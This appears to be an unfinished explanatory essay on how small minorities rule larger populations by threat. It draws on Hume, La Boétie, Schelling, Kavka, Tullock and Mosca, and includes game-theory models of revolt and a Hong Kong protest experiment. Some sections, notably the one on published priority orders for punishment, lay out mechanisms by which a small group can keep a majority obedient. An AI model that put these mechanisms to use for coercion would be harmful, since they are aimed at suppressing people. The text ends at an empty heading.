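# How a small group rules a larger population by threat

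## What rule by threat is and why it needs explaining

Rule by threat is government in which a small, organised minority gets a much larger population to obey by making disobedience dangerous. The minority is the ruling group, the larger population are its subjects, and the people or machines that carry out its punishments are its enforcers. Dictatorships, military occupations, slave societies and criminal organisations have all relied on rule by threat, usually alongside other supports such as custom, reward and belief.

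David Hume gave the puzzle its best-known form in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He found nothing more surprising than how easily the few govern the many, since the governed always have force on their side. His answer was that people obey because of their opinions. They think the government is useful to them, or that it has a right to power and that property deserves protection. Hume considered fear a secondary principle that works only where such opinions already exist, and held that even a despot has to lead his guards by their opinion.

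Nearly two centuries earlier, a young Frenchman named Étienne de La Boétie asked the same question more angrily. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550 and translated by Harry Kurz in 1942, he wondered how a million people could serve one man who has "no other power than the power they give him". He argued that cowardice could not explain it, because two men or ten may fear one, but a thousand cities cannot all be too timid to face a single person. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so the eyes that spy for him and the hands that strike for him must belong to his subjects. La Boétie concluded that nobody needs to fight a tyrant, because he will fall if the country stops serving him. He thought people keep serving largely out of habit. The first generation submits to force, and its children, who have known nothing else, obey without regret.

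La Boétie's remedy, to stop serving, would work if a nation could decide as one person does, but each subject decides separately. When one man stops serving while his neighbours carry on, the country is no freer and the police know whom to arrest. La Boétie did make an exception for a people that an armed clique has beaten in war, such as the Athenians under the Thirty Tyrants. He thought force explained their obedience well enough, but it explains less than he supposed, because the clique can be very small.

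### How few the rulers can be

Sparta is the classic ancient case. Its full citizens lived off the labour of the helots, a subject people who farmed the land. Herodotus reports in the *Histories* that 5,000 Spartan citizens marched to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC, each attended by seven helots, or 35,000 helots in all. The ratio at home may have been different. Xenophon writes in the *Hellenica* that around 400 BC a conspirator named Cinadon took a man to the edge of the Spartan marketplace and told him to count the full citizens. The man found about forty among more than 4,000 other people. He then informed on Cinadon, and the authorities arrested the plotters. These figures come from an informer's story about one crowd on one day, so they are only a rough indication.

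The ratio in colonial Africa was far more extreme and is better documented. In *The Thin White Line*, Anthony Kirk-Greene (1980) counted roughly 1,200 British administrators in the late 1930s for about 43 million people in Britain's tropical African colonies, or about one for every 36,000 inhabitants. Britain did not rule these colonies by threat alone. The count also leaves out the African soldiers, policemen, clerks and chiefs who did most of the day-to-day enforcing, so it gives little indication of how many helpers the administrators needed.

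In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume wrote that a bold man at the head of an army or faction can often gain control of a people a hundred times more numerous than his supporters. He added that at the English Revolution of 1688–89, which later writers held up as government by consent, a majority of some seven hundred men settled the succession for nearly ten million. Hume's figures are rough, but the first is close to the ratio Cinadon's man found in the marketplace.

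### What a threat is and when it works

*Credible Commitments*, a text on the game theory of deterrence, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize someone who acts against one's wishes. A promise is a pledge to reward someone who acts in line with them. A threat is credible when its target believes that the threatener would carry it out. Thomas Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that this belief depends partly on how much carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener, so people doubt a threat that would ruin whoever makes it. Compliance means doing what somebody demands, whatever one thinks of the demand or the people behind it. Consent is agreement that does not depend on a threatened penalty for refusing.

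Schelling, an American economist who wrote mostly about nuclear strategy, distinguished coercion by threat from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). People who use brute force take what they want or remove what stands in their way, while people who use coercion make someone else hand over what they want. One of his examples is the grip police use to walk a man to jail. An officer who knocks a man out has to carry him, but a hold that hurts only when the man resists makes him walk. Prison can work either way. If its purpose is to keep criminals off the streets, one measures its success by how many are locked up, but if its purpose is to deter crime, one measures it by how few people need to be.

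A small ruling group depends on threats because it needs its subjects' labour, which force alone cannot extract. Twelve hundred officials cannot harvest crops, collect taxes or run railways among forty million people by overpowering them. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, observes that military professionals dislike hearing that coercion requires the enemy's cooperation, even when someone explains that the cooperation is far from happy.

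Successful threats also take few resources, because the threatener has to punish people only when they disobey. Schelling's example is Denmark, which came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, even though violence had made the Danes submit. This makes rule by threat hard to observe, because a count of killings may be as low where people are too frightened to disobey as where they are content.

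In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling divided threats by their purpose. A deterrent threat is meant to keep someone from starting something. The threatener prepares to respond and waits, indefinitely if necessary, leaving the first move to the other side. A compellent threat, a term Schelling coined, is meant to make someone act. It needs a deadline, or the target can always put off obeying until tomorrow. It must also specify how much the target has to do, since a demand such as "go back" doesn't say how far. Often the threatener has to start inflicting the harm and continue until the target gives way, so he must be able to endure the effects on himself for that long. Schelling took an example from a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs because the captive knows he could tell them nothing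 with his throat cut.

Ruling groups use threats both to deter, as in "Do not gather in the square," and to compel, as in "Deliver your grain by the first of the month." A ban is easier to police because the forbidden act identifies the offender and everybody else can be left alone, while enforcing a delivery requires somebody to check every household. Schelling was writing about states in a crisis, however, and the contrast is weaker inside a settled regime. Once a tax has a known date and penalty, the threat behind it works much like a deterrent against non-payment.

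Neither kind of threat works unless people believe that obeying will keep them safe. "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he believes he won't be shot for standing still, so every threat contains a promise, usually unspoken, to spare those who obey. If people expect to be punished whatever they do, the threat gives them no reason to obey and some reason to run or strike first. Schelling noted that governments that want rebels to surrender often have to make an amnesty believable before the threat has any effect. The promise is harder to make when the threat is compellent, because someone who gives in to one demand has to wonder whether another will follow, as victims of blackmail do. A ruling group that orders its subjects to hand in their weapons is asking them to trust it just as they lose the means to punish it for breaking its promise.

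Rule by threat also requires room for a bargain. Obeying must be less bad for the subject than the penalty, and the ruling group must want his obedience more than it wants to hurt him. A group that only wanted its subjects dead could offer them nothing in return for obeying.

### Three subjects and a choice

Most of Schelling's bargains are between two parties, but a ruling group faces many people at once, and each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Game theory studies choices of this kind. A small invented game is enough to introduce its terms.

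Three subjects live under a ruling group that all of them want gone. Any two of them can remove it by acting together. If they do, each subject gains 4 points, whether or not he helped, and those who took part lose 1 point. Anyone who resists alone fails and receives a punishment worth −5 points. Obeying while the group stays in power is worth 0.

| How many of the other two resist | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from resisting |
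|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −5 |
| One | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 3 |

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing his own conduct alone. Universal obedience is one: whoever breaks ranks by himself drops from 0 to −5. It is stable even though every subject hates it and would be better off after a revolt. There is another equilibrium in which two resist and the third stays at home. A revolt by all three is not an equilibrium, because any of them could leave it to the other two and collect 4 instead of 3. (Patterns in which people choose at random are left aside here.)

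Two different obstacles keep subjects from revolting. The first is a coordination problem, in which each person would act if enough others did, but not otherwise. A subject is right to stay at home if he expects nobody to join him, but right to revolt if he expects exactly one other person to do so. The second is a free-rider problem, in which each person gains from a joint effort whether or not he contributes, so each is tempted to leave it to the rest. That temptation arises once the other two subjects are already in revolt.

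Both obstacles depend on how likely a subject thinks the others are to resist. Suppose he thinks each of them will resist with probability *p*, independently. Resisting then brings him 3 − 8(1 − *p*)² on average, and obeying brings him 4*p*², so resisting is better only when *p* is between one half and five sixths. Below one half he is too likely to resist alone, and above five sixths the others will probably succeed without him. Different payoffs would move both limits, and a large enough punishment would eliminate the range.

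*p* does not measure how much anyone dislikes the ruling group. All three people may loathe it, and each may know that the others do, yet each may still doubt that the others will act, because their acting depends on what they expect him to do. They lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If each of the three reads the same leaflet alone at home, none knows whether the others have seen it. If someone reads it aloud in a square where all three are standing, each sees the others hear it. Obedience remains an equilibrium even when the grievance is common knowledge, but the way out of it is easier to find. Hume recognized this problem in his account of a usurper who allows people no open communication and no time to assemble, so that those who want him gone obey him because they do not know one another's intentions.

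The game assumes that people calculate. Schelling made the same assumption because it gave him a starting point for theory, and he warned that the result might be a good approximation or a caricature. He noted that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. They also do not reliably control someone who resists out of anger or honour and no longer weighs the odds.

### Whether frightened people consent

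A subject who obeys in this game has compared two options and chosen the better one. Thomas Hobbes thought such a choice was enough to make an agreement. In *Leviathan* (1651) he held that a man who promises an enemy a ransom for his life owes the money, as long as no civil law voids the promise, and that a conquered people who submit to save their lives have covenanted to obey their conqueror. He thought fear was consistent with liberty, since a man who throws his cargo overboard for fear that his ship will sink still does so willingly. Daniel Luban (2024), in *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy*, traces much of this position to Aristotle and shows how Hobbes reworked it as the English Civil War made it more politically charged. Luban also defends the position, arguing that it withstands the usual philosophical objections and is politically better than the common-sense view that replaced it.

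Hume's essay "Of the Original Contract" argues against John Locke's doctrine that lawful government rests on the people's consent, including the tacit consent they supposedly give by staying in the country. Hume compares staying in a country to staying on a ship. A man who was carried aboard asleep, and who would have to jump into the sea to leave, does not consent to the captain's authority by remaining on board. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next is hardly freer to leave his country.

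Hume describes another case, in which a usurper drives out the royal family and governs for ten or twelve years with such strict military discipline that nobody rebels or even murmurs. When the deposed prince returns with a foreign army, the people greet him with joy. Their joy shows that they had hated the usurper all along and had obeyed him out of necessity, so their silence was not consent.

Hobbes could accept every fact in that story, because he claimed only that people who submit have chosen to do so and are bound by that choice, not that they are pleased about it. Hume thought that almost all governments began by force, but that subjects can still have a duty to obey them because society needs government. In his view, a promise adds nothing to that duty, because the same need is the reason for keeping promises. The two men therefore disagree about what creates an obligation, and the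 earlier definition of consent, which excludes fear, cannot settle that disagreement against Hobbes. It does separate obedience that rests on agreement from obedience that rests on fear of a penalty. The first kind can continue after the penalty is gone, while the obedience in Hume's story ended when the garrisons lost control.

A regime may begin as rule by threat and later rest on something else, so its early violence is poor evidence about why people obey it now. Hume thought that people obey a new government mostly from fear and necessity, but that once a family has ruled for a long time, they come to regard its members as their lawful princes and consent quite willingly. La Boétie described the same change with more disgust.

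Telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline. In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick proposed comparing what the speaker says he will do with the normal and expected course of events. The listener has received a threat if refusing would leave him worse off than that course, and an offer if accepting would leave him better off. But "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave whose master beats him every day and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for a service. The proposal is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one may be the one the listener prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so by that test the proposal is a threat.

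A highwayman's demand is clearly a threat. Without him, the traveller would have kept both his purse and his life, so refusing makes the traveller worse off on either baseline. A traveller who hands over his purse is therefore complying without consenting.

The mafia is harder to classify. Diego Gambetta (1993), in *The Sicilian Mafia*, argues that it mainly sells private protection, and that many customers get a real service for their money, such as making sure that a debtor pays or a supplier does not cheat. Protection is an expensive offer to a trader whom thieves and swindlers would otherwise rob, if the mafioso would leave him alone when he declined, but it is a threat to a shopkeeper whose main danger is the mafioso himself. The same mafioso may do both in one street, and a customer may not know which he has accepted. Governments can be hard to classify for the same reason. A group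 that rules by threat can also keep bandits off the roads, and its subjects may value that service and still want to be rid of the group.

Some populations obey because they have been misled. *Spin Dictators* (Guriev and Treisman 2022) argues that many recent autocrats rely less on terror than on manipulating information to convince citizens that their ruler is competent and public-spirited. By its classification, about 60 per cent of the dictators who took power in the 1970s depended on open fear, compared with under a tenth of those who took power in the 2000s. Such manipulation is a dishonest form of persuasion. It changes what people believe about the merits of a demand, whereas a threat changes only what will happen to those who refuse. A citizen who sincerely admires the ruler is not responding to a penalty, so he consents under the narrow definition used here, even if most philosophers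 would call consent obtained by lies defective.

Unlike rule by deception, which is in danger once people learn the facts, rule by threat can continue when everybody is fully informed, as the three subjects in the game were. Real regimes mix the two, and the dictators Guriev and Treisman describe still jail opponents, often on charges that look nonpolitical.

### Why opinion research gives the wrong numbers

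Researchers have also studied how a few people can influence a great many by looking at committed minorities, which are small groups whose members keep repeating one opinion or habit and never give it up. Their work has produced percentages that are easy to borrow for other subjects.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) describes a mathematical model in which each simulated person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker voices one of his opinions to a random neighbour. If the listener already holds that opinion, both of them drop any other; if not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except a fixed group that holds A and never changes. When that group is smaller than about 10 per cent of the population, the time until everyone holds A grows exponentially with population size,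 so in a large society the change would in practice never happen. Above 10 per cent, the time grows only with the logarithm of population size. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's press release, *Minority Rules* (2011), presented the figure as holding for any kind of network, but the article reports that the threshold shifts somewhat in sparse networks.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on people. They recruited 194 participants online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then introduced confederates who kept using another. The largest minority that failed to spread its name made up 21 per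 cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent. When the minority was below a quarter, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end, compared with between 72 and 100 per cent when it was a quarter or more. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed. Ten groups is a small sample, and Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal value.

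Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a similar naming game with language models from 2023 and 2024 in place of people. The models played in pairs, with a memory of their recent rounds, and scored points for matching. They too settled on shared names, and committed minorities could overturn them. The committed share required ranged from a few per cent of the population to well over half, depending on the model and the convention being replaced. This spread is a good reason not to treat 10 or 25 per cent as a law of society.

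None of these shares measures how large a ruling group has to be. The confederates in Centola's experiment had no more power than anybody else and could not fine people for keeping the old name. A mismatch cost both players the same. The participants also had no reason to care which name won, whereas people care a good deal about who governs them. A committed minority has to convert people one meeting at a time, but a ruling group doesn't have to convert anyone if enough people comply. Britain's administrators in tropical Africa were about 0.003 per cent of the population, a share thousands of times smaller than the lowest threshold in the human or simulated studies. Rulers can use committed minorities too. Centola and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese government pays people to steer online conversations anonymously towards national pride. This is persuasion, and it doesn't depend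 on the people in the conversation fearing anyone.

The figures don't apply any better to the people who resist. Boleslaw Szymanski, who helped develop the 10 per cent model, compared its tipping point to the fall of the dictators in Tunisia and Egypt, according to ScienceBlog's *Minority Rules*. Yet Xie and colleagues describe their model as suited to situations where changing one's opinion carries little penalty. Under a dictator, that may well be true of a private opinion, but the first people to act on it can go to prison. In the game of three subjects, all three already held the dissenting opinion and still obeyed.

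## Why people who all want the rulers gone still obey

In the game of three subjects, everybody hated the ruling group and obeyed it because each expected the others to obey. Hume denied that fear could hold up a government by itself. His argument in *Of the First Principles of Government* has four steps:

1. A tyrant is a single man, and his own strength reaches only a short way.
2. All his power beyond that depends on opinion, either our own or the opinion we presume others to hold.
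3. If he had no authority over anyone except through fear, nobody would have a reason to fear him.
4. Fear can therefore strengthen an authority that already rests on something else, but it cannot create one.

Step 3 does not follow from the first two. A tyrant is harmless if nobody will help him, but his helpers don't have to approve of him. They may be as frightened as everyone else.

In *Rule by Fear* (1983), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that people may obey a ruler none of them supports because each fears the obedience of the others. Imagine a tyrant with three guards who would all like him dead. He has ordered them to seize any guard who disobeys. Guard A obeys because he expects B and C to seize him otherwise. B would seize A because he expects C to turn on him if he refuses, and C fears B in the same way. None of the guards is loyal, and the tyrant supplies only the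 orders that tell them whom to seize.

Hume had conceded much of this when he allowed that power could rest on "the presumed opinion of others". If each person obeys because he thinks his neighbours believe in the king's right to rule, a whole nation can obey a king nobody believes in. The guards can obey without even this mistaken belief, since each can know that the other two hate the tyrant and still expect them to obey. Hume and Kavka therefore agree that a tyrant's power depends on what his subjects believe about one another, but Hume thought that someone had to believe, or be presumed to believe, that the government was useful or rightful. Kavka was right that it is enough for subjects to expect one another to obey.

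Hume better explains how such a government begins. The first person to obey the tyrant could not have been afraid of other obedient followers, because there were none yet. He probably wanted something, such as pay or the victory of a cause. Hume thought that even the hope of reward presupposes a master who already has authority or looks likely to get it. A government can therefore decay into rule by fear alone after its supporters have lost faith in it, but it is hard to see how anyone could build such rule from nothing.

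### Leaving it to others or waiting for others

Kavka's argument shows that universal obedience can sustain itself, but it doesn't explain what stops people from escaping it together. The American economist Mancur Olson gave one answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), where he argued that large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. The free-rider problem is severe in such groups because one person's contribution hardly changes the chance of success. Each member therefore holds back unless he gets a reward that goes only to contributors or is forced to help.

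Gordon Tullock, another economist, applied this reasoning to revolutions in 1971. Apolte (2015) explains in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* that Tullock treated a better government as a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they fought for it. Fighting is dangerous, so only people who expect a personal reward, such as a post in the new government, have enough reason to do it. Tullock concluded that dictators mostly fall to coups by their own officials, even when people later describe the event as a popular uprising.

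On the coordination account, people stay at home only because they doubt that enough others will join them. Fearon (2006) models this in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*. In every period, a ruler divides a sum of money between himself and the citizens, who can remove him if enough of them protest. Each protester loses something by protesting, whether or not it works. In one equilibrium, as in the game of three subjects, nobody ever protests, and the ruler keeps everything. If everyone can see how the ruler divides the money, there are other equilibria in which the citizens do better. But if each citizen sees only his own share and small protests go unnoticed, Fearon finds that the citizens always end up with nothing.

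Fearon's remedy is regular elections. If a ruler cancels an election or rigs it blatantly, the offence immediately becomes common knowledge, and people know when to rebel because the election date is fixed. This does not solve free riding, since someone who plans to leave the rebellion to his neighbours can still stay home when he knows the date.

An opponent of the regime needs different tactics depending on which explanation is correct. If people are waiting for one another, he should announce a time and place and show them how many others are coming. He could also ask them to sign a pledge to march as soon as ten thousand people have signed up. If people are free riding, the announcement gives each of them a reason to stay home, and they would sign the pledge but not march, because ten thousand marchers can manage without them. He would do better to promise participants something that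 others won't get, or to divide the work into small jobs so that everyone can see who hasn't done his.

The two explanations also imply different kinds of rebels. If free riding is the obstacle, those who rebel should be mainly ambitious insiders, but if the obstacle is coordination, many ordinary people could take to the streets at short notice. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect revolts where people are worst off. Apolte finds that neither Tullock's theory nor models of mutual expectation imply a consistent relation between how much a population suffers and how likely it is to revolt.

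### A revolt that needs an 80 per cent chance

Whether a person joins a revolt depends heavily on what happens to those who stay at home. Suppose he gains 10 if a revolt succeeds and loses 8 by taking part. He comes out 2 ahead if he joins a revolt that succeeds, and loses 8 if he joins one that fails. Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* compares the two explanations in this way, using one set of payoffs in which only participants benefit from success and another in which everybody does.

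| Outcome | Joins the revolt | Stays at home, if only participants benefit | Stays at home, if everyone benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt succeeds | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Revolt fails | −8 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, only participants benefit from a successful revolt, perhaps because they get a place in the new order or the satisfaction of having been there. If a person thinks the revolt will succeed with probability *s*, joining brings him 2*s* − 8(1 − *s*) on average, and staying at home brings him 0, so joining is better only when *s* is above 80 per cent. Universal obedience is an equilibrium because a lone rebel would lose 8. Universal revolt is also an equilibrium because success is certain when everyone else revolts, and joining then brings 2 instead of 0, so the same people with the same grievances could end up either obeying or revolting.

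In a large population, a small difference in what people expect of each other can decide whether they revolt or obey. Suppose there are 1,000 subjects and a revolt needs 600 of them. A subject who thinks each of the others has an independent 57 per cent chance of joining should put the revolt's chance of success at about 3 per cent. If he thinks each has a 63 per cent chance of joining, he should put it at about 98 per cent. He becomes willing to join when he thinks each of the others has a roughly 61 per cent chance of joining.

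Tullock assumes instead that everyone benefits if the revolt succeeds. Someone who stays home then gets the full 10, while those who fought end up with 2. If one person's participation doesn't change the outcome, joining leaves him 8 worse off whether the revolt succeeds or fails. Universal revolt is no longer an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is universal obedience.

One man's presence would make a difference only if exactly 599 others turned out. If he were sure of that number, he should join them, but no one in a crowd can be sure of it. Even with the expectations about turnout that make him most likely to be decisive, the chance is about 2.6 per cent, and it would have to be above 80 per cent for him to join.

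Most real revolutions fall between the two cases, because they bring some benefits to everybody and some only to those who took part. With a cost of 8, universal revolt is stable only if at least 80 per cent of the benefit goes to participants alone, which is a demanding condition. But the cost of joining may be much lower when the revolt succeeds. Apolte's model includes punishment only where the government survives, since a fallen government can't punish anyone. If joining a successful revolt costs 1 instead of 8, only 10 per cent of the benefit has to be reserved for participants. Free riding is therefore a weaker explanation of obedience to a threat than of, say, a village's failure to mend its road, because rebels escape most of the penalty if they win, while villagers have to do the digging even if the road gets mended.

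Shadmehr offers another solution to Tullock's paradox. He accepts that everyone shares the benefit, but assumes that people also care about one another. In a larger society each person is less likely to decide the outcome but would help more people if he did, and the two effects roughly cancel out. In Shadmehr's model, a person on the verge of joining a revolt among 1,000 people puts his chance of deciding the outcome at 1 in 1,000. With the payoffs used here, he would have to care about each of the other 999 about 80 per cent as much as he cares about himself if he faced a loss of 8, and about 10 per cent as much if he faced a loss of 1. Ordinary sympathy might be enough to make people accept the smaller loss, but it is unlikely to make them accept the larger one.

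### Why a hundred can beat a thousand

The ruling group also has to act together, and it usually manages to. The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca thought this was why minorities always govern. In *The Ruling Class* (1896), he argued that a hundred men who act together will defeat a thousand who do not, because they can deal with the thousand one at a time. He added that the hundred can act together more easily because there are fewer of them.

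Mosca was right that organisation can outweigh numbers. A hundred rulers who know one another can agree on a plan in one room. Their leader can reward those who do their part and punish those who don't, and the spoils go to members. Tullock's free-rider problem, in which people leave the work to others because they will benefit anyway, therefore hardly arises. Each of the thousand people they rule faces all hundred alone. If the thousand happened to rebel on the same day, the rulers would lose their advantage because they could not punish everyone at once.

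Liberty Fund's *Hume and Liberty, Simple and Complicated* quotes Hume's explanation of why small groups organise more easily. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each easily learns what the other intends and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could hardly manage it, because two problems grow with numbers. They would struggle to agree on so complicated a plan (the coordination problem), and each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest (the free-rider problem).

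The arithmetic supports his claim. If three of five conspirators have to act, the chance that one man's choice is decisive can be as high as 37.5 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent in the crowd of 1,000. The conspirators can also find out what the others intend far more easily, because five people form 10 pairs, while 1,000 people form 499,500.

Small size cannot be the whole explanation, though. Many villages, congregations and guilds are as small as the ruling group, and some are well organised, but they still don't rule. The rulers have weapons and offices that these groups lack, and they can break up rival organisations while they are still small or set them against each other. Five conspirators may also agree on everything and still be too few to hold a city. Mosca's claim holds best when the minority has organised first and can keep the majority from doing the same.

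According to Apolte, Tullock believed that the collective-action problem protects a dictator almost perfectly from the public but much less well from the officials around him, who are few enough to solve it.

### Students who were told how many others would march

Majorities do sometimes organise. About half a million people marched in Hong Kong on 1 July 2003 against a proposed national security law, and the government withdrew it. The march became an annual event, and in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues used the 2016 march to study how people respond when they learn that others plan to protest. Earlier studies had mostly examined successful protests after participants knew the outcome.

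Researchers surveyed students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology a week before a march. Each student reported whether they planned to go, then guessed what share of the other students surveyed planned to go and what share would turn up. Close guesses earned a small payment. About 17 per cent of the students planned to march. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure, then asked everyone to guess the turnout again. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. The final sample was 1,234 students.

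The news pushed students in opposite directions, depending on what they had guessed about the others' plans:

| Earlier guess about others' plans | Effect of the news on expected turnout | Marched without the news | Marched after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% (873 students) | up 4.5 points | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Above 17% (361 students) | down 9.5 points | 0.9% | 7.3% |

When students learned how many of their fellow students planned to march, those who had underestimated the number became less likely to go, and those who had overestimated it became more likely to. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of turnout a student expected lowered that student's own chance of marching by a little over half a percentage point.

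If the students had been waiting for one another, news of a bigger crowd should have brought more of them out. The usual objections to such experiments don't explain the result either, because students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took the march's popularity as a sign that it was worthwhile, would have moved in the opposite direction. But the percentages represent only 37 marchers in all, and just one of the 113 students who had guessed high and did not receive the news marched. The drop among students who had guessed low is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

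Free riding is only one possible explanation for this result. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that some students may have felt the march had enough people without them, which is Tullock's explanation. But the students also believed that a bigger protest was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a violent crackdown, so some may have stayed away out of fear. Others may have wanted to show their commitment, which is easier in a small march.

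Shadmehr replies that the answer depends on how many people a protest needs. If a protest among 1,000 subjects needs only 50 people and someone already expects 100, hearing that 200 are coming makes him less likely to be needed. If it needs 600 and he expects 400, hearing that 500 are coming makes him more likely to be needed. On this view, free riding dominates when the goal is modest, as it was in Hong Kong in 2016, and coordination dominates when the goal is to overthrow a regime. Shadmehr also concludes that, in some circumstances, a regime is more likely to fall if overthrowing it takes a larger share of the population, because more people feel that they are needed.

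Cantoni and colleagues limit their claim similarly. The Hong Kong government of the time tolerated small marches but might have suppressed a large one, so extra marchers could add to everyone's danger. Where the police attack protests of any size, extra marchers lower the risk to each person, and people have more reason to wait for one another. Those conditions are closer to rule by threat in the strict sense, so the experiment provides its weakest evidence about regimes where fear matters most.

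Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, object to how Cantoni and colleagues measured beliefs. Cantoni and colleagues paid students for guessing turnout to within two percentage points, which rewards a student for naming the turnout he thinks most likely. But his decision to march should depend on the average of all the turnouts he thinks possible, which may be quite different. Suppose he thinks the most likely turnout is 14 per cent, but his average is 27 per cent. When he hears that the true figure is 17 per cent, his guess goes up and his average goes down. If he then stays at home, he looks like a free rider, although he is doing what the coordination account predicts. Canen and Chakraborty estimate that, for more than a third of the students, the guess and the average would have moved in opposite directions. Cantoni and colleagues had noted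 the difference themselves, and pointed out that it vanishes if beliefs are symmetric around a single peak.

The objection most weakens the result for students who had guessed low. A student who had guessed 35 per cent and then heard 17 almost certainly lowered his average as well as his guess, and students like him became more likely to march. The result for these students, who had guessed high, is also statistically stronger, although it depends on a comparison with the group in which only one student marched.

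People may be willing to leave a march to thousands of strangers but refuse to go without their friends. This may be a simpler reason why they wait for others in some protests and leave it to them in others. Cantoni and colleagues doubt that the news they gave students changed what the students expected of close friends, whose plans they probably already knew. In a related experiment, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues found that people they had induced to protest were still more likely than others to attend a year later, even though their political beliefs had not changed. The effect was strongest where the researchers had also involved many of their classmates.

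## How a threat to punish a few can deter everyone

Subjects who cannot join forces to remove a ruling group can still disobey it individually, and if enough of them do, the group cannot punish them all. Its punishment capacity is the number of people it can punish in a given period. This depends on how many enforcers, courts and cells it has, and is usually small compared with the population. But a group with a small capacity can make everyone obey if its subjects know whom it will punish first.

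Suppose a ruling group demands something from each of 1,000 subjects, such as a tax payment. A subject who obeys loses 20. The group can punish 50 people a year, and each person punished loses 100. It punishes only those who disobey. Disobedience does not bring the group down, and a subject who disobeys and escapes punishment loses nothing. Each subject tries to keep his average loss as low as possible.

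Suppose first that the enforcers choose at random among those who disobey. A subject's risk then depends on how many others disobey with him:

| People who disobey, including him | His chance of punishment | His average loss from disobeying | His loss from obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 20 |
| 250 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 500 | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5 | 20 |

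Universal obedience is an equilibrium, because anyone who disobeyed alone would lose 100 instead of 20. Universal defiance is also an equilibrium, because each subject then loses 5 on average and would lose 20 by obeying. A subject does better to obey if he expects fewer than 250 people to disobey, and to disobey if he expects more.

Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, used a classroom to illustrate this situation in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about a 2009 paper he wrote with Beau Kilmer. A teacher with a well-behaved class can give her full attention to the one boy who throws a spitball, and the other children learn not to try it. In an unruly class, she is too busy breaking up a fight to deal with him. Early accidents can lead the same teacher and children to either situation. Kleiman and Kilmer concluded that a temporary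 increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if it tips the group from bad behaviour to good. In the example of the ruling group, being able to punish more than 200 people for one year would make disobedience a bad choice even if everyone disobeyed. Once subjects had come to expect obedience from one another, the rulers could go back to being able to punish only 50.

The group can also deter everyone without extra enforcers by announcing a priority order for whom it will punish first if several people disobey. Say it numbers its subjects from 1 to 1,000 and publishes the list. Subjects 1 to 50 now face certain punishment if they disobey, whatever anyone else does, so they obey. Subjects 51 to 100 can work out that this leaves the group's capacity to punish 50 people unused. They would therefore be punished if they disobeyed, so they obey too. The next 50 reason in the same way, and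 after 20 steps the argument reaches the end of the list. Universal defiance is no longer an equilibrium, because the first 50 would obey even if everyone else disobeyed.

The group has punished nobody, and its subjects have given up 20,000 between them. If they had all disobeyed, they would have lost only 5,000 from the group's 50 punishments.

A group that punishes harshly enough doesn't need a known order of punishment. When everyone disobeys and the enforcers choose at random, each subject has a 5 per cent chance of being punished. Any penalty above 400 then means an average loss of more than 20, so he obeys whatever he expects the others to do. The fewer people the group can punish, the higher the penalty must be. If it could punish only one person, a random penalty would have to exceed 20,000, while a penalty of 100 would in theory still be enough with a known order.

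### Why an unused threat can be used again

A threat to punish a few can deter everyone because a threat that succeeds doesn't have to be carried out, so it can be used again. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005), in *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect*, contrast this with rewards. A criminal threatens to destroy a painting worth $100 unless its owner pays him $90. The owner pays, but the criminal repeats the threat the next day, and after paying twice the owner has spent $180 to save a $100 painting. Someone who offers a $100 reward has to pay it the first time it works, so he can't offer the same money again.

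The ruling group would need at least 20,000 to pay 1,000 subjects for their obedience, but in theory it could threaten them in sequence with the ability to inflict only one punishment worth 100. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest give the extreme example of a dictator who has a single bullet and rules six billion people. The others would benefit if one person refused to obey, because the dictator would use up his bullet and lose his power over them, but nobody wants to be the one who is shot.

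### A tenth who never obey

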